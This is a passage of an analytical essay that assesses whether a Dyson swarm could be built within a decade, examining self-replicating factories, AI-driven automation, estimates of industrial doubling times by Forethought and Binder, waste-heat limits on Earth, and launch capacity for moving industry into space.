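Shubov gives up full closure at the start. His "guided" factory makes metals and simple parts, and Earth supplies the complicated machinery. Operators on Earth control a factory on the Moon, while astronauts run the ones on Mercury, Mars or the asteroids. He doesn't specify a starting mass or a doubling time, but he expects the setup stage to take about ten years. After roughly 50 doublings, the colonies would generate 3 × 10^24 watts of electricity, a little under 1 percent of the Sun's output.

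The crew must also be imported, and it grows almost as fast as the factory. Shubov expects tens of thousands of astronauts after 10 to 12 doublings, and a billion people in space 15 to 18 doublings later. No ten-year schedule could supply that many people. He thinks a factory that runs without people is beyond current technology, and suggests that perhaps only a civilisation with a finished Dyson sphere could build one. The claim that a swarm could be built within a decade assumes that such a factory would come first.

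Superhuman AI would make the most difference here, since it could replace the astronauts and remove the need to import a crew. But because AI runs on chips, it would also increase the need to import them, and chips are the hardest part for the factory to make.

Ellery tries to simplify the problem by using as few materials, kinds of part and manufacturing processes as possible. He starts from the RepRap, a 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts but can't assemble itself or print its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors. He concentrates on motors because lathes, milling machines, pumps and rovers are largely arrangements of motors. Lunar soil is a poor source of the metals in strong magnets, so his motors use coils instead. For computing, he considers relays and vacuum tubes. He gives no mass or copying time for a complete factory and sets aside the problem of lunar dust, but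 he concludes that self-replicating machines are within reach. *Self replicating probes in SETI* goes further, describing the technology as "under development and imminent" and reporting a way to 3D print neural-network circuits.

A factory of this kind could not make the computers that superhuman AI needs, so the AI would have to direct the factory from elsewhere, and more factories would need more direction. Simple local controllers might handle most of the routine work, but nobody has shown that a factory can run on them.

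### What living things prove

The NASA engineers report one argument that living organisms are machines, so the Earth's biosphere proves that machines can reproduce. A cell gathers material, refines it, makes parts, assembles them, obtains energy and controls the whole process, all in a space too small to see. So no law of physics forbids a compact machine that copies itself.

Freitas cautions that organisms also need a well-stocked environment, and he compares our air, water and food to a chemical stockroom. Animals depend on other organisms to make complicated molecules for them. Plants are a better model for a factory in space because they start from carbon dioxide, water, minerals and sunlight.

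But plants don't refine aluminium or make computer chips. Their chemistry takes place in liquid water at mild temperatures, and exposed water boils away or freezes in a vacuum. They build with proteins and cellulose, which would not last long near Mercury. Evidence that machines of metal and silicon can copy themselves has to come from human industry, which does so only with constant help from people, on a planet with air to breathe and water for cooling. A factory for the swarm would have to copy metal and electronics as large-scale industry does, but unattended, as small living systems do, and in a vacuum. No example of that exists.

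### Estimating how long invention takes

Predictions in this field have a poor record. In 1981, Freitas and Zachary required only that the technology be conceivable with two decades of dedicated research. They described a planned Japanese factory in which robots would make robots with just 100 supervisors, and a Japanese study that named self-reproduction as a goal for automated factories. Forty years later, Shubov wrote that nobody had built a self-replicating factory. This history shows that factories can have good automation for a long time and still need a few workers. It isn't strong evidence that self-replication is very hard, since nobody funded the two decades of dedicated research.

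In their July 2026 Epoch AI essay, Denain and Ho propose a better way to estimate these times. Researchers would choose one technology, define it concretely, and state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can operate. They would then estimate how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

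Denain and Ho argue that others haven't already done this kind of analysis. Economists mostly predict AI's effect on GDP, and we couldn't infer from a hundredfold rise in GDP whether anyone could build a particular machine. Armstrong and Sandberg's work is closer, but Denain and Ho would add explicit assumptions about AI to it. They can think of only one public analysis that includes such assumptions, Binder's solar power design.

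Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such work to be useful. Denain and Ho reply with examples of past success. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they existed. Denain and Ho admit that they picked cases that support them, but the examples are still good evidence that calculation can show what is possible long before anyone builds it. They are much less helpful for predicting dates. Tsiolkovsky had the physics right, but rockets still took four decades, and the proposed method would have to work out how far a billion AI workers could have shortened that time.

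Superintelligence may be impossible to model, so Denain and Ho suggest starting with AIs that only match the best human experts. If a billion of those could develop a technology within a few years, then smarter ones surely could too. If the analysis found that expert-level AIs would fail, superhuman ones might still succeed, so it could support the claim that a Dyson swarm could be built within a decade but not refute it. Such a finding would at least show which superhuman ability the claim depends on.

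We can roughly test the method on Shubov's guess that designing the system that shapes and assembles parts might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years of theoretical and experimental work. If the figure is 300,000, a million AI workers as fast as human experts, dividing the work perfectly, would finish in under four months, and a billion would finish in under three hours. The three-hour figure is not credible, because the calculation treats experiments as if they were thinking, when they have to be carried out in the physical world.

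### Could AI manage without people?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate whether AI could take over the physical work. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. They define "self-sufficient AI" as AI with enough mines, power plants, chip plants and robots to keep growing if every human died. This amounts to a fully closed industry on Earth. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

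Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra says manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and both agree that these are not yet very useful. She suspects the main problem is their "brains", in which case better AI would quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies also fall short, noting that a human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderates the debate, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that engineers have the sensors to record training data for this kind of touch. She also gives the usual reply, that robots could rely on different senses, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar.

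Lee stresses the importance of repair. He contrasts a prototype that runs for an hour or two and breaks after a few days with a human body that works for decades. Once a good prototype exists, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He mentions a delivery robot that seemed to work well when he saw it six years earlier but still isn't widespread.

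These delays only partly apply to a swarm. Ordinary robots have to be cheap enough to compete with human workers, but the builders of a first factory could spend far more on a few thousand good ones. The factory could also be designed to suit the robots. Lee himself says that clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs, and Ellery makes a similar point about keeping the work area predictable. The first factory also wouldn't require self-sufficient AI, because people could help build it.

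Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, which is a bigger problem for a swarm than for industry on Earth. This works well in a warehouse, but in an industry that doubles 40 times, the last 1 percent of labour also doubles 40 times, just like the last 1 percent of mass. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. For the swarm, that number has to fall to nearly zero, or at least stop growing.

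They also argue over tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but never write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because the thousands of specialists who knew which settings prevent which faults would be gone. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this work, because it is profitable to automate. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Collier points out that companies have less reason to automate the making of the many humbler products that chip plants depend on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work.

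Cotra's answer is convincing about whether AI could learn the work, but less so about how quickly. Trial and error in a chip plant can go no faster than production, and a batch of advanced chips takes around three months to make. Even if an AI needed only five full rounds, they would take more than a year.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls self-replication a near-term capability for humanity but questions whether language models, the leading kind of AI, are suited to the job. He thinks they fit the human social world better than the physical one because they don't learn by sensing and moving. Cotra notes that developers have begun to train robots in physical settings by imitation and by trial and error. If that training works as well as it did for language, Ellery's objection will be much weaker.

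### What more thinking can shorten

Much of the work is thinking. To design a factory that can make all its own parts, designers have to find each part it can't make, add a machine to make it, and check what new parts that machine needs. Fast AI workers could do this for thousands of alternative designs at once. They could also write the control software, plan production and search everything engineers have published about smelting or motors. If superhuman AI arrives, this part of the job might take weeks.

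Wear tests are harder to speed up. Shubov describes how General Electric ran a turbine driven by potassium vapour, a candidate for power stations in space, for 5,000 hours (nearly seven months) and found negligible erosion of its blades. AI could test a hundred turbines side by side, or use harsher conditions to make them wear faster. But to find out how a new turbine looks after 5,000 hours of normal use, someone has to run it for that long or trust a simulation that nobody has checked.

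Ellery's attempts to make a printable motor ran into problems that a superhuman engineer might have foreseen on paper. His first version had too much friction because the 3D printer laid down plastic in coarse layers. A metal version worked but turned only about once per second, because its wires had to heat up and cool down. He discarded a third design because it relied on quartz, which is known to be brittle. He then printed a steel core for a more conventional motor, but the struts holding it together would have let stray currents flow through it. The effects of a year of lunar dust on a chemical plant would be harder to foresee, because nobody has the data.

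Testing a self-replicating factory also takes at least as long as the factory needs to copy itself. Its builders have to let it finish a copy, then let that copy build another to check that it works as well as the original. This would take two years with NASA's copying time of one year, or about six months with a copying time of 89 days. Some faults would take longer to appear. If tools lost 1 percent of their accuracy with every copy, the loss would be hard to notice after two generations but would reach about a third after 40.

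The builders could save time by starting to expand before they finished testing, and by correcting faults in later copies. The risk is limited because old designs soon make up a small share of the machines in a fast-growing industry. The remaining danger is a fault that prevents the factories from making the corrected part.

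## How fast an automated industry could double

Once the first self-replicating factory is built, its copies must multiply fast enough to finish the swarm within a decade. Starting from the world's present power supply, industry would have to double every 89 days. Estimates for a fully automated industry range from a few years per doubling to about ten days. They differ mainly because the slow estimates cover a whole economy that uses today's machines, while the fastest covers only the energy supply.

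### From better workers to robot factories

In a 2025 note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson divide industrial growth into three stages. First AI directs human workers, then robots take over the physical work and build more robots, and finally atomic-scale machines build almost anything physics allows. Hadshar and Davidson call the note rough and have limited confidence in its methods.

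AI could raise industrial output without any new kinds of machine by directing human workers. Workers could wear phones that record video and sound, and an AI could use the recordings to give each of them specific advice, improve the factory's procedures and coordinate large projects. To estimate the gain, Forethought compares average workers and firms with the best ones. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. If AI brought everyone up to the top level, and people who had lost office jobs doubled the manual workforce, output would rise by a factor of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Forethought rounds down to ten.

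These factors probably overlap, since some of the best firms do well because they employ the best workers. A doubled workforce also needs more machines to work with. But even the full tenfold gain would provide only a little over three of the 41 doublings, so it would help a swarm mainly by getting the first robot factories built sooner.

### Why robots might double about once a year

The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Forethought makes two estimates of how fast that number could double if robots built more robots, using today's machines and cheap AI to control them.

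Forethought estimates that an automated industry could double in a year or less. In 2022, US manufacturing added value equal to about half the value of its physical capital, so if it made only factories and machines, it could build as much capital as it already has in about two years. Automated factories could run day and night, and superhuman management might get two to four times as much out of them. The estimate also allows for the time it takes to build complex factories.

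The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and does twice as much per hour produces six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

This estimate is too optimistic because the price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, whose owner can spread its cost over perhaps ten years. If robots double every year, most factories are new and must recover their cost in about a year, which raises the charge tenfold. Building factories in weeks instead of years also costs more. These corrections lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, but savings on human design and office work bring it back to about one.

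Forethought's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, though its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". If the doubling time stayed constant, 41 doublings would take 41 years at one year each and 123 years at three years each.

### If robots become easier to make

Forethought expects growth to accelerate, because the same industry can make robots twice as fast if they become twice as easy to make. It estimates how soon this would happen from experience curves, which relate a product's cost to how much of it people have made. Across the whole economy, cumulative production has to double about three times before costs halve. Computer hardware takes 1 to 2.5 doublings, and energy industries take 2 to 10. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

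We can use this range to test the ten-year schedule. In the table, the doubling time starts at one year and the industry doubles 41 times. In the last column, the doubling time stops falling at six weeks, which is one of Forethought's guesses at a limit and how fast a rat population can double in good conditions.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Total time with no limit on speed | Total time with a six-week limit |
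|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 9 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 12 years |
| 10 | 19 years | 19 years |

Acceleration could therefore bring a swarm within the decade, even though yearly doubling can't. Acceleration at the whole economy's rate would leave one to four years to invent the first factory. But the result depends heavily on the initial doubling time. If robots took two years to double at first, every figure in the middle column would double, and the whole economy's rate would give 12 years.

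The experience curves also can't continue indefinitely. Forethought estimates that Earth receives enough sunlight to power 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people had built when it wrote the note. Extending the curves that far gives a doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. Nobody could build a robot factory in less than a second, so some physical limit must stop the acceleration first. Forethought also warns that another type of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and slow the whole industry's growth.

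The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that research productivity is falling sharply, so each further improvement takes more research than the last. Experience curves already reflect some of this, because they record how much costs fell in practice. Superhuman AI could also supply far more research than people ever have. But the curves come from industries on Earth. At the whole economy's rate, industry would reach the limit of the Earth's sunlight in less than six years and would by then be doubling every few weeks. It would then have to keep up that pace in space, with new machines and much less experience.

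### What input-output tables show

Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles, estimates the doubling time from much more detailed data. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. One entry might show how many cents' worth of electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns. Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the economist Wassily Leontief used input-output tables in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

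To see how a table gives a growth rate, imagine an economy with a single industry. Each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and energy and *d* dollars of replacements for worn-out machines. It also requires a stock of machines and buildings worth *b* dollars. If the industry puts everything that remains into new machines and buildings, it grows at the rate

r = (1 − a − d) / b

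Suppose *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5. Then 40 cents of every dollar of output are left for new machines, and it takes 50 cents' worth of machines to produce one more dollar a year. The industry therefore grows at a rate of 0.8 per year and doubles in about ten months.

Binder's calculation does the same for 398 industries at once. It finds the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest possible rate. John von Neumann showed how to find this rate. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent in the United States today.

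Labour doesn't limit this growth, because the economy builds its own robot workers. Binder assumes humanoid robots that cost $30,000 and computers that run their AI. At $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock earns back its price in six weeks. If every plant also runs day and night, with pauses for maintenance, the maximum growth rate is 0.79 per year. Allowing for poorer ores, more expensive energy and construction delays lowers this to 0.59, a doubling time of 14 months. Tables for other rich countries give broadly similar results.

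In Binder's original calculation, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years. Binder understates this in the later summary, writing that a tenfold increase in these costs would have no significant effect on growth.

Binder and Forethought both estimate a doubling time of about a year, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because their methods are related. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with the idea of comparing a factory's output with its capital, which is a simpler version of the same calculation.

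The first version of the calculation still includes many things that only people need, such as office buildings, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Without them, Binder gets a maximum growth rate of 1.15 per year with today's mix of energy sources, or 0.88 after allowing for construction delays. If the economy runs entirely on electricity from ordinary solar farms, the rate before delays drops to 0.48, because solar farms take much longer to make up for what goes into building them.

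Changing how things are made could speed up growth further. Today's factories use a lot of expensive, durable machinery to save on wages, which makes little sense when robots are cheap and the economy doubles every year. Binder finds that older American methods would often allow faster growth. A steel mill in 1947, for example, employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel. An automated economy that used the best methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017, along with cheaper machines that wear out sooner, could grow at a rate of between 1 and 2 per year.

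The table gives the time each of these rates would take to reach the one-tenth target from today's power supply.

| Type of automated economy | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Time for 41 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, with dearer mining and energy, and delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 48 years |
| Without offices and other human needs, current energy | 1.15 | 7 months | 25 years |
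| Without human needs, solar electricity | 0.48 | 17 months | 59 years |
| Best mix of known methods | 2 | 4 months | 14 years |
| Ten-year schedule | 2.83 | 89 days | 10 years |

Even the best mix of known methods is too slow to build a Dyson swarm within a decade, and Binder says that known methods can't do much better. Meeting that deadline would therefore require either the kind of acceleration that Forethought describes or a new kind of manufacturing. If invention takes a few of those years, the industry would have to double even faster.

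The rates in the table are also maximums. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the calculation assumes that robots can do every job and that the owners reinvest all of the output. Binder estimates that the economy would double every 20 months if they reinvested only half.

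Binder considers what happens if robots can't do every job. If one task in 20 still needs people, workers from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. He thinks we will probably have automated the last tasks by then. This is reassuring for an economy, but 20-fold growth is only a little more than four doublings. Even if only one task in a thousand needed a person, workers would run short after about ten doublings.

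Today's economy also couldn't start growing at the maximum rate, because it has too few factories that make machinery. Binder calculates that if half of all output went into investment and new plants took half a year to build, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. If a swarm had to wait for that first doubling, the other 40 would have to take about 52 days each to finish within a decade. The builders could avoid some of this delay by starting with a small industry that already has the right mix of machines. This industry would need more doublings, but it could grow at its maximum rate from the beginning.

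### A solar panel that lasts one year

Binder also considers how fast industry could grow with better technology, beginning with energy. As in the Mercury model, the energy payback time limits growth. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy powered by such panels can't grow by more than a factor of e in that time, even if nothing else requires energy.

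Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because they have to survive outdoors for decades. In an industry that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help build its replacements, so Binder designs one to last a year. It is a plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One captures visible light and the other near-infrared.

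Each square metre of the panel weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4 megajoules to make. In a sunny place, it receives about 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night. It turns a quarter of that into electricity and loses a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. At that rate, it generates as much energy as it took to make in about 28 hours.

The system also has to store power for the night and carry it to factories. Binder uses aluminium power lines and batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission raises the payback time to about ten days. The panel accounts for a sixth of that, and the converters, cables and power lines for nearly two-thirds.

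The design uses some unproven parts. Nobody yet mass-produces panels with two perovskite layers. A catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, but researchers have only shown that it works for hundreds of hours. The panels also contain caesium and iodine, and building enough of them to supply about five times the world's present power use would exhaust known reserves of both. Binder expects that seawater could supply more iodine and that a caesium-free perovskite could be used instead.

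### Adding the factories

The payback time of ten days leaves out the energy needed to build smelters, panel factories and trucks. That energy matters when industry grows quickly. At a growth rate r, the average machine is 1/r old, which is ten days if r is 0.1 per day. A smelter that old has processed little material relative to the energy used to build it. If the machines ran for decades, that energy would be spread over so much material that leaving it out would hardly matter.

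Binder works out how long each type of machine must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. For an aluminium smelting cell this takes 16 days. Aluminium accounts for about three days of the system's payback time, and multiplying the two figures gives about 46 square days before rounding. Adding up all the steps in the same way gives a total, C, of 154 square days. If T is the payback time without factories, the growth rate has to satisfy

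C·r² + T·r = 1

With T at 10.4 days, the growth rate r is 0.054 per day, so the doubling time is 13 days. Without the factories, it would be about seven days. Binder then adds the time needed to process materials and build the factories, which is two to three weeks for most plants and up to five weeks for the hottest. The delay equation from the Mercury model also applies here.

| Design | Payback time without factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
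|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Binder finds that the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month even if every step between mine and power line adds another twelve days of waiting. As a check, he replaces his lightweight factories with ones that need as much capital as today's. The system with storage and long power lines then doubles in 32 days, not counting delays.

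All of these figures easily meet the 89-day requirement, so energy production needn't prevent such fast growth, but they don't show that the rest of industry could grow that fast. In the tables for today's economy, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 per year. The economy would still take about five and a half months to double, and 19 years to reach the one-tenth target.

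### Chips, robots and vehicles

Binder expects mining and smelting to grow about as fast as energy, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips. These have much longer supply chains, and it is hard to calculate from basic physics how fast anyone could make them.

A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck even for yearly doubling. Another suggested that it may be hard to expand production of the most advanced chips but quite feasible to make many more simpler ones. Binder (djbinder) replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so the economy can make up for long production times by starting more chips earlier. He added that he hadn't investigated this in detail. He also assumes that running an AI worker takes roughly as much computing as a human brain does. If it took a thousand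 times as much, he wrote, growth could slow a great deal, though he doesn't expect that to last.

Binder's reply works well for yearly doubling. A batch of advanced chips takes about three months to make, and an industry that doubles every year grows by 19 percent in that time, so chip plants have to start 19 percent more chips than the industry currently needs. If the industry doubles every 89 days, they have to start twice as many, which is expensive but not absurd. If it doubles every 16 days, they have to start about 49 times as many. Long before growth got that fast, chip production would go from a small part of the economy to a large one.

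The plants themselves cause a longer delay. If a chip plant takes a year to build and set up, and its builders use materials at a steady rate, the average tonne sits there for about six months before it helps produce anything. With a doubling time of 89 days, industry would quadruple in that time. So chip production may not rule out a ten-year schedule, but it makes it very unlikely that all of industry could double every two weeks using anything like present methods.

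### Near Mercury, energy is no longer scarce

Energy would be even less of a constraint for an industry near Mercury. A panel there receives about 9,000 watts per square metre without interruption, 45 times the average for a sunny place on Earth. Even today's silicon panels would take only about eight days to generate the energy used to make them. Binder's thin panel, if it still converted a quarter of the light, would produce about 2,250 watts per square metre, so in half an hour it would generate the 4 megajoules per square metre used to make it.

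The panel would not survive there in its present form. A flat sheet that absorbed all this light, turned a quarter of it into electricity and radiated the rest from both sides would reach at least 220°C, well above the melting point of the plastics in the panel. Engineers would have to use more heat-resistant materials or reflect some of the light. But a panel in open space needs no staples to hold it down in the wind and no protection from moisture, and it needs no batteries if it never passes into shadow.

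The exact amount of energy needed to make a panel of the new design hardly matters. Even if it took a hundred times as much, the panel would generate that energy in about two days. In the Mercury model, a panel takes 2.7 days to generate the energy used to make it. With a lag of one month, the delay equation then gives a doubling time of 12 days. Cutting the 2.7 days to half an hour, about 130 times less, only reduces the doubling time to just under four days. To grow faster than that, the builders would have to shorten the lag, so they should be willing to use extra energy if it saves time.

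The limit is then how quickly machines can make more machines. In Binder's tables for today's economy, the machine-tool industry needs about 29 days of its own output to replace everything that goes into it, directly or through its suppliers. If machine tools were the only constraint, industry could double in about 20 days. Doubling the whole economy takes several months because many such constraints act at once. More sunlight would not speed up a lathe that already runs day and night, so building a swarm in a decade would require much more productive machines as well as plenty of power.

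### Fast-growing organisms and very small machines

Living things show that complex objects can multiply much faster than today's industry. The fastest algae double every couple of hours. Forethought doubts that such simple organisms could build an economy, so it looks at animals with brains, which can adjust their behaviour to what they sense. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought imagines machines that would multiply like this and then switch to building other things when an AI instructs them to. It considers days or weeks a plausible lower limit on the doubling time of robots.

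This is good evidence that physics allows something as complicated as a rat to double in six weeks. But the six weeks don't include the months it took to grow the rats' food, or the growth of the farm, whereas a self-replicating industry has to expand its mines, refineries and power supply along with its robots. Algae don't need a farm, but as Binder points out, they can't generate electricity, form large, stable structures or send energy over long distances.

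Small organisms grow quickly partly because they have more surface for their weight, which lets them take in material faster. A reader of Binder's series, commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, argues that ordinary machines would also work faster if they were smaller. He says most industrial processes run five times faster when everything is five times smaller, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. He estimates that an economy of miniature machines could double in about five weeks, and a small part of it could make full-sized goods while the rest kept multiplying.

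If the industry doubled every five weeks, the 41 doublings needed to build a swarm would take about four years, less than a decade. But the five-week figure is one engineer's rough estimate, and nobody has built such an economy. Smaller machines also need more precise parts, because an error that would not matter in a large bearing can jam a small one.

Nanotechnology takes miniaturisation much further, down to machines that assemble materials atom by atom. Binder leaves it out of his main calculation, but he explains why it wouldn't automatically allow industry to double in hours. Chemical bonds limit how much energy a battery of a given mass can store, and they also determine how much energy it takes to make. A battery usually takes more energy to build than it can hold in one charge. Metal wires have similar limits, however precisely they are made. A nanotechnological economy that stored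 power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double.

If the tiny machines did everything on the spot, without storing or moving power, the thickness of the panels would limit how fast energy production could double, and Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days. A swarm comes closer to this case than an economy on Earth, since collectors in constant sunlight don't need to store power for the night. The collectors could also use the power where they are, unless the factories are on a planet some distance away.

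Neither Binder nor Forethought estimates how long it would take to invent such machines. If it took nine of the ten years, the industry would have to complete all 41 doublings in the final year, or one about every nine days.

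## Moving industry off the Earth, and the delays of working in space

Most of the growth towards a Dyson swarm has to happen in space, because industry on Earth would overheat the planet after about nine of the 41 doublings. Rockets could lift only a tiny part of that industry, so industry in space would start far smaller. Regular shipments between planets would then slow its growth.

### How much growth the Earth can host

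The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 70 percent of what reaches it, and radiates the same amount of heat back into space. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels add to this, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The planet then warms until it radiates the extra heat as well. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming as

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

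where T₀ is the present average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin, and Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. S is the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the share that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The fourth root appears because a body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature.

| Power use (watts) | Doublings from today | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
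|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 (today) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 10^15 | 5.6 | 2 | 0.6°C |
| 10^16 | 9 | 20 | 6°C |
| 10^17 | 12.3 | 196 | 47°C |

The formula may slightly underestimate warming. For regions that give off 1.2 watts per square metre, it predicts 0.36°C of warming, while the climate simulations that Balbi and Lingam use as a check gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The oceans would take years to warm fully, so a fast-growing industry could exceed these levels for a while. But if industry doubles every 89 days, its waste heat grows 17-fold in a year, so the delay allows only a few more doublings.

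The ground already absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it, so solar panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. If Binder's thin panels covered all the land on Earth, they would supply about 6 × 10^15 watts, which is 300 times what the world uses now, or a little over eight doublings. If the panels reflected a tenth of the light, Balbi and Lingam's formula for solar heating would give about 20 watts per square metre of extra heat, as much as 10^16 watts of fusion power would add. This estimate is probably too high, because clouds account for much of the light that the Earth reflects, and they would still reflect it above the panels.

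Industry on Earth therefore has to stop growing at around 10^16 watts, unless its owners are willing to make much of the planet uninhabitable. On the ten-year schedule, it would reach that level in a little over two years, with 32 doublings left.

### Launching the first factory

Elon Musk's company SpaceX launches most of what goes into orbit. Musk told investors that its Falcon rockets carry about 2,500 tonnes a year, which he put at 80 to 90 percent of the world total (Gerut, 2026, *‘Pure insanity’—Elon Musk details SpaceX’s plan*). The company's share prospectus gives a similar percentage and a total of about 7,400 tonnes since 2023 (Fortune, 2026).

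NASA's self-replicating lunar factory would weigh 100 tonnes, only 4 percent of what the Falcons launch in a year. But a rocket to the Moon also has to carry its fuel. The rocket equation gives the ratio of its mass before and after it burns that fuel:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv/u)

Here Δv is the change in speed and u is the speed of the exhaust, about 3.7 kilometres per second for a methane engine. Going from low Earth orbit to the Moon's surface takes a Δv of about 5.9 kilometres per second, so each tonne that lands requires about five tonnes in orbit. If tanks and engines make up half of what lands, each tonne of cargo requires ten. The factory then needs 1,000 tonnes in low orbit, or 40 percent of a year's Falcon launches.

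Mercury is much harder to reach. A spacecraft speeds up as it falls towards the Sun, and Mercury has almost no atmosphere to slow it down. A direct flight to the surface requires a Δv of about 16 kilometres per second, so delivering the same factory would require at least 15,000 tonnes in low orbit, or six years of Falcon launches. A spacecraft can save fuel by flying past planets to change its speed, but this takes time. The European and Japanese probe BepiColombo left Earth in October 2018 and was due to enter orbit around Mercury in November 2026.

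SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, could make both trips much easier. Carrying 150 tonnes per flight, it could launch the lunar factory in about seven flights and the Mercury factory in about a hundred. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released satellites there (Wall, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time ever*, 2026). An engine problem ended that flight hours early (Khaleej Times, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026). On 13 November, Starship put 26 more satellites into orbit (UA.News, *Starship launches 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit*). SpaceX lost the booster, but the next day its launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time (Infostart, *Történelmet írt a SpaceX, épségben visszatért a Starship*, 2026). SpaceX has not yet flown an upper stage twice, which it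 must do routinely to make launches cheap.

Launch capacity is therefore unlikely to prevent a first factory on the Moon, but supplying its descendants is harder. Suppose the factory imports 1 percent of its mass from Earth and doubles every 89 days. If every Falcon launch carried its supplies, the rockets could keep up for about seven doublings. Musk wants to launch a million tonnes a year and eventually 10 million. The larger figure is 4,000 times what the Falcons launch now, but it would allow only 12 more doublings.

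Rockets also can't carry the Earth's industrial growth into space. Suppose they put 10 million tonnes of industry there, with 100 kilowatts of power for each tonne, the ratio that TechSpot reports Musk using for future AI satellites. This industry would have a trillion watts, a twentieth of what the world uses now. To reach the one-tenth target within a decade, it would have to double 45 times, or once every 81 days. A single 100-tonne factory with the same ratio would have to double 62 times, or once every 59 days. Growth on Earth helps mainly by making a larger first shipment possible.

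Building the collectors on Earth is not feasible. Even if they weighed only 100 grams per square metre, like Binder's panels, launching 10 million tonnes a year would take 280 billion years to put enough of them at the Earth's distance from the Sun to capture a tenth of its output.

### Metal, glass and solar cells from lunar soil

Growth in space depends on making things from local material, and engineers have carried out some of the steps on Earth. Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil. Its process melts the soil at about 1,600°C and passes an electric current through it to separate iron, silicon and aluminium from oxygen. Blue Origin said the silicon was more than 99.999 percent pure and that it could make cover glass for the cells from the by-products.

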